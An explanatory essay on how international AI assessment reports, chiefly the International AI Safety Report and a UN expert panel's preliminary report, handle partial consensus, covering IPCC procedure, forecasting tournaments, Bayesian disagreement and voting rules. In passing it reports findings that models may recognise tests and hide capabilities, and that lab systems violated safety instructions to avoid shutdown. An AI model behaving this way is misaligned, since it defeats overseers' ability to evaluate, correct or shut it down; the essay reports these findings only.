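# Compromise and consensus in international AI reports: how they are drafted and why full agreement is rare

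## What these reports are and what counts as agreement in them

In international assessment reports on artificial intelligence (AI), experts from many countries review existing research on what AI systems can do, what good and harm may come of them, and how people might manage the risks. The experts do no new research. The main readers are governments, many of which lack the technical staff to examine the technology themselves. The two most important reports at present are the International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report), which first came out in an interim edition in 2024, and the preliminary report that a United Nations panel of 40 experts published in July 2026. The writers do not promise in either case that every contributor agrees with every sentence.

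### Four kinds of document

People use the word "consensus" for at least four kinds of document on AI and climate, and its meaning varies among them, mainly because different people decide the final text.

The Safety Report is an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The second full edition had a writing team of over 30 people and more than 100 contributing experts in all (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Over 30 countries and international organisations nominate people to an Expert Advisory Panel, whose members give only technical feedback. The writers have full discretion over the content, and the Chair has ultimate responsibility for it. Yet the writers warn that the text does not necessarily represent the views of the Chair, any individual writer or adviser, or the governments that supported the work, which, taken literally, means it is possible that nobody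 believes all of it.

The UN panel (the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI) is a standing body with a mandate from the UN General Assembly to report every year. Its first publication is the *Preliminary Report*. The members serve in a personal capacity, and according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel, the UN neither reviews nor approves their findings. The panel as a whole is responsible for them. Bengio co-chairs it with the journalist Maria Ressa, and two other members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the 2026 Safety Report. Agreement between the two reports is therefore not fully independent, because some of the same people worked on both.

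Governments play a much larger part in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN agencies set up in 1988 and which now has 195 member countries. Hundreds of scientists volunteer to write its assessments (IPCC, 2024), and governments then give two levels of agreement. Their delegates go through the summary for policymakers line by line, with the scientists in the room, until the delegates agree. Governments accept the long underlying chapters as a comprehensive, objective and balanced view without discussing each line (IPCC, 2024).

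The Bletchley Declaration, which twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to at a summit in England in November 2023, is a negotiated political text, not an assessment. The operative verbs in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) are "affirm" and "resolve". The governments accepted some factual claims in it, including that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, but cited no research for them. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) describes the declaration as recognising "a shared consensus" on opportunities and risks, but this consensus consisted of delegations agreeing on a page of text. The signatories also pledged to build a shared scientific understanding of AI risks, and the Safety Report grew out of that pledge.

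### From Bletchley to the UN panel

- **1–2 November 2023.** Governments meet at Bletchley Park and agree the declaration. The plan for an international scientific report becomes public at the same summit.
- **17 May 2024.** The interim edition appears as the UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, in the month of the Seoul summit.
- **22 September 2024.** The UN General Assembly adopts the Global Digital Compact, in which it decides to set up a scientific panel on AI and a separate policy forum.
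- **January 2025.** The first full edition of the Safety Report comes out ahead of the Paris summit.
- **26 August 2025.** Member states create the UN panel through the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), also known as resolution 79/325.
- **February 2026.** The second full edition of the Safety Report comes out ahead of India's AI Impact Summit. In the same month the General Assembly appoints the UN panel's 40 members.
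- **1 July 2026.** The UN panel releases its preliminary report, five days before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance opens in Geneva.

The panel's next annual report is due for the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, which leaves little time to produce it. At the launch of the latest report, Ressa told reporters that the members, most of whom had been strangers in February, wrote the text in about a month and a half. The IPCC, by comparison, advertised its 2007 assessment as six years' work.

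### Five words for agreement

The UN panel's summary includes the sentence "Reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous AI systems are lacking." In a hypothetical split, 38 of the 40 members accept it, one has doubts but can live with it, and one thinks it is false. Whether the panel agrees on the sentence then depends on how agreement is defined.

| Term | Meaning | Result for the sentence |
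|---|---|---|
| Full agreement (unanimity) | Every participant accepts every statement | Fails, and would fail on the doubter alone |
| Consensus | No participant keeps up an objection, though some may not fully agree | Passes only if the member who thinks it false stops objecting |
| Broad consensus | Participants accept the report as a whole without each endorsing every point | Can stay in, provided both members accept the report as a whole |
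| Majority | More than half, or some higher fixed share, vote in favour | Passes easily: 21 votes are enough, or 27 under a two-thirds rule |
| Endorsement | A government publicly backs the finished text | No answer: the 40 members do not speak for governments |

Consensus is the most ambiguous of these because it depends almost entirely on what dissenters do rather than what they believe. The UN says its panel was created "by consensus", and the General Assembly recorded the resolution as "adopted without vote". Nobody insisted on a vote, but members could still have had many private doubts.

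When a text can be adopted only by consensus, any country that insists on its objection can block it. In March 2013, Syria, Iran and North Korea did this at a UN conference on the Arms Trade Treaty. A few days later the General Assembly adopted the treaty by 154 votes to three, with 23 abstentions, according to the legal commentary *What is the Meaning of “Consensus” in International Decision Making?* Opinion can hardly have changed much in those few days, but the Assembly, unlike the conference, could decide by vote.

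On paper, the IPCC handles disagreement without a veto or a vote. Its principles (IPCC, 1998) require participants to use their best endeavours to reach consensus. Where they cannot, they explain the differing views and record them on request. The IPCC (2024) also requires lead authors to record any scientifically valid view that they cannot reconcile with the consensus. If the one member who rejects the test sentence had a respectable technical case, IPCC lead authors would have to include it in the report.

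The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes in its disclaimer that it does not expect any member to endorse every point, and that members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the findings. ("Unilateral" seems to be a mistake for "unanimous".) Such disclaimers are common. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2024) put a similar one on a paper about international AI assessments, giving the large number of authors as the reason. The panel's disclaimer is honest, but readers cannot tell from it alone which sentences a member would reject, or whether any member would reject one.

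Ressa made a stronger claim at the launch, where she said that everything in the report had cleared a high bar of evidence and negotiation, and called the result "the minimum we all agree on", according to the United Nations' machine-generated transcript. If that were literally true, the report would meet the standard of full agreement and the panel would not need its disclaimer. Perhaps she meant the headline findings, which all 40 members may well accept. The disclaimer is the safer guide to the text as a whole, since it appears in the report itself, for which the panel is responsible.

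Before the General Assembly settled the panel's terms, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) proposed that a separate advisory council approve the annual report, by consensus if possible and by a two-thirds majority if not, with footnotes for dissenting opinions. Member states did not adopt this proposal. Their resolution 79/325 sets the panel's size, its conflict-of-interest rules and its duty to report, but it creates no approving council and no rule for settling a dispute over a sentence. A vote produces a count, but a two-thirds majority can hide a lot of dissent. If 13 of the 40 members thought the test sentence false, it would still pass, and a government would surely want to know that the vote was 27 to 13 and not 38 to one.

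People use the word "endorsement" loosely. In the UN panel's disclaimer, it refers to individual members endorsing particular points. The IPCC uses it for everything governments do to a finished report, from line-by-line approval of the summary to acceptance of the chapters. A government that nominates an adviser to the Safety Report does not endorse any of the report by doing so, even if the adviser submits many comments.

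### Evidence, wording and action

Panel members can agree on what the evidence shows, how to word it, or what to do about it, and they can agree on any one of these without agreeing on the others.

On jobs, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites one study in which employment fell by roughly 15%, in relative terms, among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, and another in which Danish data showed effects near zero. An economist who expects mass unemployment and one who expects none can both accept these findings and still disagree about how to summarise them. The panel wrote that the studies so far leave it unclear how AI will affect the labour market. It could instead have led with early signs of harm to young workers in one large economy. Both sentences fit the evidence, but they would give different impressions to a minister who reads only the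 summary. A government that accepts both the findings and the panel's wording must still decide whether to pay for retraining, change its taxes or wait.

Experts can also agree on the wording while disagreeing on the substance. A key takeaway of the 2024 interim report was that experts disagree about the pace of future progress, with some supporting the possibility of slow progress, others rapid or extremely rapid. Experts on every side of that dispute can accept that sentence. A reader who counted the sentences that all the experts accept would therefore overestimate how much they agree about AI.

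Governments can also agree on what to do without agreeing on why. Two governments may both want developers to test their models before release, one because it fears biological weapons and the other because it fears fraud, even if they interpret the evidence differently. The Bletchley signatories resolved to cooperate on risk while noting that their approaches may differ with national circumstances.

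At the UN launch, Bengio made a simpler distinction, between truth and preferences, and argued that mixing the two distorts the truth. He gave the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries as an example. His distinction leaves out wording, where the mixing mostly happens, because a delegate who dislikes a policy seldom needs to dispute a measurement if softening an adjective is enough.

### "Policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive"

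All three expert bodies try to avoid telling policymakers what to do. The usual formula, that a report should be policy-relevant but not prescriptive, comes from climate assessment. The IPCC says its reports may present projections under different scenarios and discuss what various responses would imply, but do not tell policymakers which action to take. For example, a report can say how much warming to expect if emissions follow a certain path, but not that emissions should be cut. The UN General Assembly wrote nearly the same phrase into the UN panel's mandate, and Bengio and colleagues make no specific policy recommendations in the Safety Report either.

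The UN panel supplies evidence and leaves policy to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which member states created through the same resolution. There, governments and others discuss policy, drawing on the panel's report. Bengio argues that recommendations would politicise the panel's work and spoil its ability to supply evidence. At the launch, an Agence France-Presse reporter objected that the IPCC had spent decades describing the climate problem without success, and that many of its scientists had ended up campaigning. Bengio answered that the Dialogue has the political mandate, and that scientists, including himself and Ressa, remain free to argue for policies outside the panel.

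The line between describing and recommending is hard to maintain in practice. On languages and cultures that current AI systems serve badly, the UN panel writes that "proactive investment is needed". It calls a UN-based platform for talks between developers, states and scientists "one promising option". Both statements are mild, and most readers would probably agree with them, but they are about what to do. Still, the rule against recommending policy lets a panel agree on much more. Experts who would never agree on a policy can often agree on a description, and their remaining disputes are then, at least officially, about evidence and wording.

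### Failure or normal result

Partial consensus is agreement on some statements in a report while others remain disputed or are left out. Whether it is a failure of the process or its normal result depends a good deal on what one thinks science is for. *Scientific Consensus-seeking* (De Pryck and Hulme, 2022) describes a view on which the same evidence leads disciplined minds to the same conclusion. People who hold it take remaining dissent as a sign that the experts did not try hard enough or that someone was biased. Defenders of the IPCC have relied on this view, and so have many of its critics, who think a single minority opinion is enough to discredit the whole report. De Pryck and Hulme contrast this view with the argument that requiring experts to speak with one voice pushes them to agree too early, and that a visible, credible minority can make a scientific body more trustworthy.

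The ambiguity about what counts as agreement long predates international AI reports. In the foreword to the IPCC's first scientific assessment, in 1990, John Houghton acknowledged "a minority of opinions which we have not been able to accommodate" and then called the assessment authoritative.

Neither the Safety Report's writers nor the UN panel promised full agreement, so agreement among 38 out of 40 would not be a failure by their own standards. It is harder to judge whether broad consensus was the right thing to promise, and whether the remaining disagreement comes from the state of the evidence or from haste, politics and the way people draft such texts.

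## Why informed experts, governments and regions still disagree

Much of the disagreement behind an international AI report exists before anyone starts drafting, though haste and politics explain some of it. Informed people disagree about AI because the evidence is limited or conflicting, they started with different beliefs, and they use the same words for different things. They also have different values, and some of them stand to gain from a particular answer. Most disputes have several of these causes, but separating them is still useful because more research can settle a dispute over evidence but does little to settle one over values.

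### Aumann's theorem

In theory, rational people who are open with each other should not go on disagreeing about facts. The best-known argument for this is a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann about priors and posteriors. A person's prior is the probability they give a claim before they see some evidence, and their posterior is the probability they give it afterwards. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that two people with the same prior must have the same posterior for a claim if their posteriors are common knowledge, even if they have seen different evidence. Common knowledge is a demanding condition, because both people must know both posteriors, each must know that the other knows them, and so on without end.

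To prove this, let M be the smallest set of possible situations that the two people commonly know they are in. M divides exactly into the different states of information that the first person might have. In each of these, that person's posterior for the event must be the same number, q₁, or it would not be common knowledge. The probability of the event given M is a weighted average of these posteriors, so it is also q₁. The same steps for the second person give q₂. Since the two share a prior, they assign the event the same probability given M, so q₁ = q₂.

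An expert panel meets almost none of the conditions of Aumann's theorem. A computer scientist who has watched AI pass one test after another and an economist who studies how slowly firms adopt new machines do not start with the same prior. Panel members also lack common knowledge of each other's posteriors. When the 40 members of the UN panel affirm broad agreement with their report, none of them learns what probability a colleague gives to a particular finding. The proof also requires both people to judge the same event, update correctly and report honestly. Lederman (2015), in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, identified four further assumptions that Aumann used without stating them in the theorem, and concluded that even people with the same prior can agree to disagree. The theorem is also only about probabilities, and two people who give an event the same probability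 can still disagree about what to do.

### Conflicting evidence: young workers in America and Denmark

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) contrasts falling employment among young Americans with near-zero effects in Denmark, and takes this as evidence that the same technology can have different results under different institutions. This is plausible, since American and Danish employers hire, train and dismiss people under very different rules. If so, both findings are correct, and neither country's results can safely be used to predict the other's.

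Another explanation does not require the two countries to differ. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) point out in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* that the economists Humlum and Vestergaard did find a fall in early-career employment in Denmark, similar to the American one, but did not find a strong link between the fall and firms' use of generative AI. Suppose that young people's employment in exposed occupations drops by 15% both at firms that use AI and at firms that do not. A researcher who compares exposed occupations with other occupations will find a 15% drop, while one who compares the two groups of firms will find no effect, and both will be right.

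The panel's sentence about institutions therefore goes further than the two findings support. Experts who think AI is already costing young people jobs can point to the American data, while those who suspect a general change in demand can point to the Danish data. The second group can also point to another result that Karger and colleagues cite, that wages in the most exposed American sectors have not fallen. Better data could, in principle, settle this dispute.

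Experts have much less evidence about the most severe risks, because nobody has observed an AI catastrophe. They rely on laboratory tests instead, but the United Nations panel warns that models may recognise when someone is testing them and may hide what they can do. A test that finds no danger could therefore mean that the model is safe or that it recognised the test, and experts can reasonably disagree about which is more likely.

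### The same evidence from different starting points

Two people can also see the same evidence, interpret it the same way and still disagree widely. Suppose one expert gives AI a 25% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, and another gives it 0.1%. An evaluator then finds that a model can copy itself to other computers and avoid shutdown. Both experts agree that such a finding is five times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not.

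Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities, is easiest to apply to odds. Here it multiplies each expert's odds by five. The first expert's odds rise from 1:3 to 5:3, a probability of 62.5%, and the second's rise from 1:999 to 5:999, or about 0.5%. The table shows the effect of further independent findings of the same strength.

| Findings so far | First expert | Second expert | Gap in percentage points |
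|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.1% | 24.9 |
| 1 | 62.5% | 0.5% | 62.0 |
| 2 | 89.3% | 2.4% | 86.8 |
| 3 | 97.7% | 11.1% | 86.5 |
| 4 | 99.5% | 38.5% | 61.0 |
| 5 | 99.9% | 75.8% | 24.1 |

The gap between the two experts' estimates grows before it shrinks. After five consecutive alarming findings, both experts are worried, but their estimates are about as far apart in percentage points as when they started. Neither has made a mistake. The first expert's odds are 333 times the second's in every row, and shared evidence doesn't change that ratio as long as they agree on how strong the evidence is.

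In practice, experts would often also disagree about how much a piece of evidence should change their views. The United Nations panel reports that AI systems in laboratories have violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Someone who thinks a determined tester could get almost any model to do this, whether or not it is dangerous, would hardly change their estimate of the danger.

### Months of discussion and little movement

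Researchers have tested whether discussion can close such gaps. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events up to about two years ahead. Both groups forecast threats to humanity, exchanged arguments and could earn money by persuading others. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* puts the median probability of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6% among experts and 1% among superforecasters. The groups disagreed most about AI.

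Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side changed the other's views much in four months. They argue that this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence as Bayes' rule requires. It is less puzzling if participants were looking for support for what they already believed, on questions too distant for anyone to prove them wrong soon. Those most worried about AI also overestimated how worried the others were, so participants did not know each other's updated probabilities, let alone have common knowledge of them.

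The format may have contributed. Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement complained of slow written threads, hasty notes and big teams of anonymous usernames. Some of the gap between the groups may also come from who signed up. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

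The Forecasting Research Institute then ran a smaller, more intensive follow-up. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, published in March 2024, describes how 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 looking for the causes of their disagreement. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. The worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Little of even this small convergence came from the discussion. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

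Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the result. The groups also agreed on how capable AI would become, with both giving about a 90% chance that it would outperform humans on nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. Their disagreement seems to have been more about starting assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried participants started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, and they put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps.

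Participants also looked for questions that would have answers by 2030 and might bring the two groups' views closer together. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could replicate itself and avoid shutdown. On average, learning the answer would close about 5% of the gap between the groups. The organisers chose people because they disagreed, so the experiment is a poor measure of how divided experts are in general, but it is decent evidence of how hard such views are to change.

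The two sides' forecasting records so far do not help settle their disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports scores for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that events had settled by 2025. Across those questions, superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate, and a participant's accuracy had no clear relation to their views on long-run risk. Both groups had underestimated AI. For example, superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the date it did so, and domain experts had given it an 8.6% chance.

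### The expert panel of 2025 and 2026

The institute now surveys a much larger group every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) analysed the first three rounds, with 339 experts from universities, industry and policy. Uncertainty within each expert's own forecast accounted for 49% of the total variation in the forecasts, and differences between experts accounted for 51%. Even if the experts had agreed completely on their best guesses, about half of the variation would have remained. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar answers as groups, so balancing a panel by discipline would not ensure a balanced range of expectations.

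One question was whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven famous mathematics problems, and people had solved one of them. A quarter of the experts put the probability above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%. Progress on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, has been faster than these experts expected. Their median forecast was a top score of 75% by 2030, but the United Nations panel puts the leading score in 2026 at 88%.

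Fast progress of this kind did not change most panelists' general outlook much. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question about how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where electricity is at level 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of people who had also taken part nine months earlier. About three quarters stayed within one level of their first answer, and the experts' average rose only from 7.86 to 8.06. A whole level is a big step, though, so this comparison does not show smaller changes. The share of experts who thought "technology of the century" the most likely outcome grew from 38% to 53%.

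In the next round, experts estimated the probability of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. Their median estimate for such a catastrophe by 2100 was 2% if AI progresses slowly until 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. Their disagreement was more about politics than computer science, because they differed on whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before a very large one happened.

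### Different meanings of the same word

Some disagreements shrink when the question changes. In the 2023 experiment, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked about a wider set of severe harms over the next thousand years, including a collapse in human well-being. The sceptics' median was 30% and the worried group's was 40%, much closer than their medians of 0.12% and 20% on the narrower question. Much of their dispute was about timing. The median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic expected this by 2450.

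The term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) causes more trouble, because people use it for systems of very different ability. In its 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote in the same post gives a different definition, based on outperforming the best humans. The institute asked when most panelists would agree that AGI exists. The median expert gave an 80% probability that this would happen before 2100 and, assuming it did, a median date of 2050.

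Other forecasts from November 2026 are much earlier. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. Two days later, in a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040.

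Experts may well disagree widely about when AGI will arrive, but the gap of more than twenty years between these forecasts does not prove it, because the forecasts use different milestones. "Minimal AGI" presumably sets a lower bar than outperforming top professionals in every office job, and full automation sets a higher one. The survey question is also harder to compare with the others because it asks people to predict other people's opinions. Confusion over that kind of wording has already led the Forecasting Research Institute to revise its description of a forecast of rapid AI progress after readers objected, according to a comment thread under its *Introducing LEAP*.

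### From capable AI to a changed world

Some experts who agree that AI will become very capable still disagree about what will happen next. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and will probably keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what the models can do. They take the automation of AI research seriously but do not assume that it will lead to superintelligence. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

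Economists' forecasts suggest that much of the disagreement is about AI's economic effects. Karger and colleagues asked for forecasts of the American economy under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, which let them separate beliefs about the technology from beliefs about its effects. Disagreement over the long-run economy came mainly from beliefs about the effects. Even if AI surpassed people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030, the economists forecast annual growth of about 3.5%, which has precedents in the decades after the Second World War. Some theorists think that AI able to do both production and research could cause an unprecedented acceleration in growth.

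People from both camps worked on the 2026 Safety Report. The writing group included Kapoor, Bommasani and Tom Davidson, who has argued that AI research could speed itself up dramatically. The senior advisers included Narayanan; Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could take control from humans; and the economist Daron Acemoglu, who has estimated that AI will add only around 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years, was an informal reviewer.

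This group seems very unlikely to agree on a single forecast, and the published text does not contain one. It describes a slowdown, continued progress at current rates and a dramatic acceleration as all plausible between now and 2030. Davidson and Narayanan could both accept that, although they would presumably give the three outcomes very different probabilities.

### Different values

Values matter because people cannot decide how much to spend on avoiding an event from its probability alone. On a simple expected-cost calculation, a precaution that costs C and would prevent a loss of L is worth taking when the probability of the loss is greater than C divided by L. If L is a thousand times C, the threshold is 0.1%, and the median sceptic and the median worried participant from the 2023 experiment should both want the precaution. If L is only a hundred times C, the threshold is 1% and the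 median sceptic should refuse it.

Weighing the cost of a precaution against the loss it could prevent takes evidence, but also judgements about how much freedom developers should have and how much future generations matter. People who disagree widely about the risk can still want the same policy. One sceptic in the Forecasting Research Institute's experiment thought that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25% chance.

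People can also agree on the forecasts and disagree about policy. The median expert thinks that rapid progress would raise the probability of a catastrophe this century from 2% to 10%. In a later round, the forecasters also considered how rapid progress might improve health, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* mentions over a million fewer deaths from disease and a ten-year jump in life expectancy. Two people could accept all of these numbers and still disagree about whether to slow AI down or speed it up, and better forecasts would not settle their dispute.

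The "evidence dilemma" in both the Safety Report and the UN report is partly a dispute of this kind. If governments act early, they may lock in rules that do not work, but if they wait for proof, they may act too late. If two ministers read the same report, the one who fears useless regulation more than a rare disaster will ask for more evidence before acting than the one with the opposite fear.

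### Different interests

Discussing interests in a scientific report is awkward because it sounds like an accusation. But interests can affect a dispute without anyone lying, for example by determining what people measure and publish. The United Nations panel notes that companies largely design the methods used to evaluate the safety of their own AI systems, and that government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share. In 2025, private companies produced 91% of notable AI models. An outside expert who distrusts a reassuring test and a company scientist who trusts it may be reasoning equally well from different information.

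Company leaders also have reasons to make AI sound powerful, since this attracts investors and staff. Their forecasts are often far more dramatic than those of other experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) attributes to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, a forecast of a 25% chance of human extinction within a few decades, and contrasts this with the expert panel's 2% for an AI-related catastrophe by 2050. These are not good enough reasons to dismiss the leaders' forecasts, however. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored predictions against 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters had underestimated progress the most and AI experts somewhat less, while company leaders had overestimated it only slightly. This supports the leaders' judgement on the speed of progress, but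 it is much weaker evidence for their judgement on extinction.

Governments also have commercial and strategic interests. According to the United Nations panel, the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI computing clusters in 2025, and China had 15%. A government with most of the world's AI hardware and one with almost none may accept the same findings and still disagree about whether to restrict exports. Countries that rely on foreign models also risk losing access to them. The issue became more pressing on 12 June 2026, when the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

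### Regional priorities

The forewords to the 2026 Safety Report show how governments can support the same document for different reasons. In *Enabling equitable access to AI for all*, India's electronics and IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, writes that for India and the Global South, AI safety is closely tied to inclusion and institutional readiness, and calls for responsible openness of AI models and fair access to computing power and data. *Building a secure future for AI through international cooperation*, by the British minister Kanishka Narayan, mentions the UK's AI Security Institute. The difference is one of emphasis, since Vaishnaw also says that safety and security remain critical, and Narayan also wants inclusive growth.

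The emphasis makes sense given how unevenly people use AI. Bengio and colleagues report that more than half the population uses it in some countries, while adoption is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. The 2026 edition concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition covered. Many governments are more likely to face those problems first. Bengio and colleagues expect other assessments, including the UN panel's, to cover them.

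The UN panel gives much more space to access. AI developers serve only a small fraction of the world's more than 7,000 languages well, although the panel cites an estimate that over 1,000 now have the social, digital and data foundations for meaningful inclusion. It also reports that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, take no part in the major discussions on governing AI. To these countries, a debate about whether superintelligence will arrive in 2028 or 2050 can look like a debate among the few countries that might build it.

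These priorities probably conflict most directly over openness. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained model for anyone to download. A country can then adapt the model to its own languages, keep sensitive data at home and continue using the model whatever the developer later decides. But other people can remove the safeguards, and the developer can do almost nothing to stop misuse. The United Nations panel describes both the benefits and the risks. A health ministry that needs a medical assistant in a local language and a security agency worried about biological weapons can both accept this description and still want opposite policies.

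The goals of access and safety conflict less over language than people usually suggest. The panel reports that models produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little training data than in English, and that safeguards may not fit local patterns of use, such as when a scam in East Africa works through mobile money in a local language. Testing models in more languages would help both people who want better access and people who worry about misuse, so governments with quite different priorities could agree on it.

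## What happens when many judgements are combined into one text

Competent, sincere experts who very rarely disagree can still fail to agree on a whole report. Suppose that each of the UN panel's 40 members accepts any given statement with probability 0.99, and that all these judgements are independent. All 40 members accept a given statement with probability 0.99⁴⁰, or about 0.67. A report with 50 such statements needs 2,000 acceptances, and the probability of getting them all is 0.99²⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 in a billion.

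With the same numbers, partial agreement is much easier to reach. On average, the members raise 20 objections, which fall on about 17 statements, and everyone accepts the other 33. For even a 50% chance of full agreement on the report, each member could reject only about one statement in 2,900. Larger groups are less likely to agree. At the original rejection rate, a hundred people, roughly the number who contributed to the 2026 Safety Report, would have a 37% chance of all accepting a given statement.

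Experts do not judge independently, because they read the same papers and find the same questions hard. If all 40 members always judged alike, they would accept all 50 statements with probability 0.61. A more realistic assumption is that objections cluster on a few hard statements. Suppose each member accepts 45 easy statements with probability 0.999 each and five hard ones with probability 0.909 each, so that the average is still 0.99. The members then agree fully on about 43 statements, compared with 33 when they judged independently and all statements were equally hard. Their chance of agreeing on all 50 is slightly lower than in that case, because at least one member almost always objects to each hard statement.

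Deliberation can change how likely members are to reject a statement, since they can persuade each other or reword it until the objector accepts it. If discussion cut each member's rejections from one statement in 100 to one in 1,000, the chance of full agreement on 50 independent statements would rise sharply to 14%, but the panel would still probably fail to agree on all of them.

### Unanimity and two-thirds

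A two-thirds rule, such as the one once proposed for the UN panel, is far more forgiving. It requires 27 votes out of 40.

| Chance that each member accepts a statement | All 40 accept it | At least 27 accept it |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 67% | over 99.9% |
| 95% | 13% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 1.5% | over 99.9% |
| 80% | 0.01% | 98% |
| 70% | under 0.0001% | 70% |

These figures assume that people vote the same way under both rules, which they may not. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) models jurors who think about when their own vote matters. If a conviction has to be unanimous, a juror's vote matters only when all the others vote to convict. A juror with private doubts may then reason that the others probably have good evidence of guilt, and vote to convict too. When every juror reasons like this, unanimity can lead to many wrongful convictions and many wrongful acquittals.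 A panel member who would be the only one of 40 to object to a sentence in a report is in a similar position.

People seem to behave like this. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* describes groups of three or six people making a jury-like choice. When unanimity was required, a large fraction voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their own information pointed to innocence, although the groups' final decisions did not fully match the theory.

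Discussion makes the choice of voting rule matter less. Goeree and Yariv (2011), in *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, compared simple majority, two-thirds and unanimity. Decisions differed clearly between the rules when participants could not talk, but were much more similar when they could, and talking improved the results under every rule. In a theoretical model by Chan, Lizzeri and colleagues, in *Deliberating Collective Decisions*, committees deliberate longer and decide more accurately under rules closer to unanimity, while impatient members do more damage under majority rule. But the benefit of stricter rules depends on having time to deliberate, and the UN panel had little time for its preliminary report.

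### The discursive dilemma

Voting sentence by sentence can also produce a text that contradicts itself, even if every voter is consistent. Suppose three reviewers, Amina, Boris and Clara, vote on three statements about AI and productivity. To keep the example simple, they all agree that economy-wide gains will be large if and only if task-level gains are large and carry over to the whole economy.

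| | Task-level productivity gains are large | Such gains carry over to the whole economy | Economy-wide gains will be large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amina | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Boris | Yes | No | No |
| Clara | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A report that follows the majority on each statement accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Legal scholars first noticed the problem in courts, where judges may vote on whether a contract was valid, whether the defendant breached it and whether the defendant is liable. A group can even reject the conclusion unanimously. *Aggregating sets of judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes three employees who consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Majorities think that the danger is serious, that the device works and that the cost is bearable, but none of the three thinks they should give up the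 rise.

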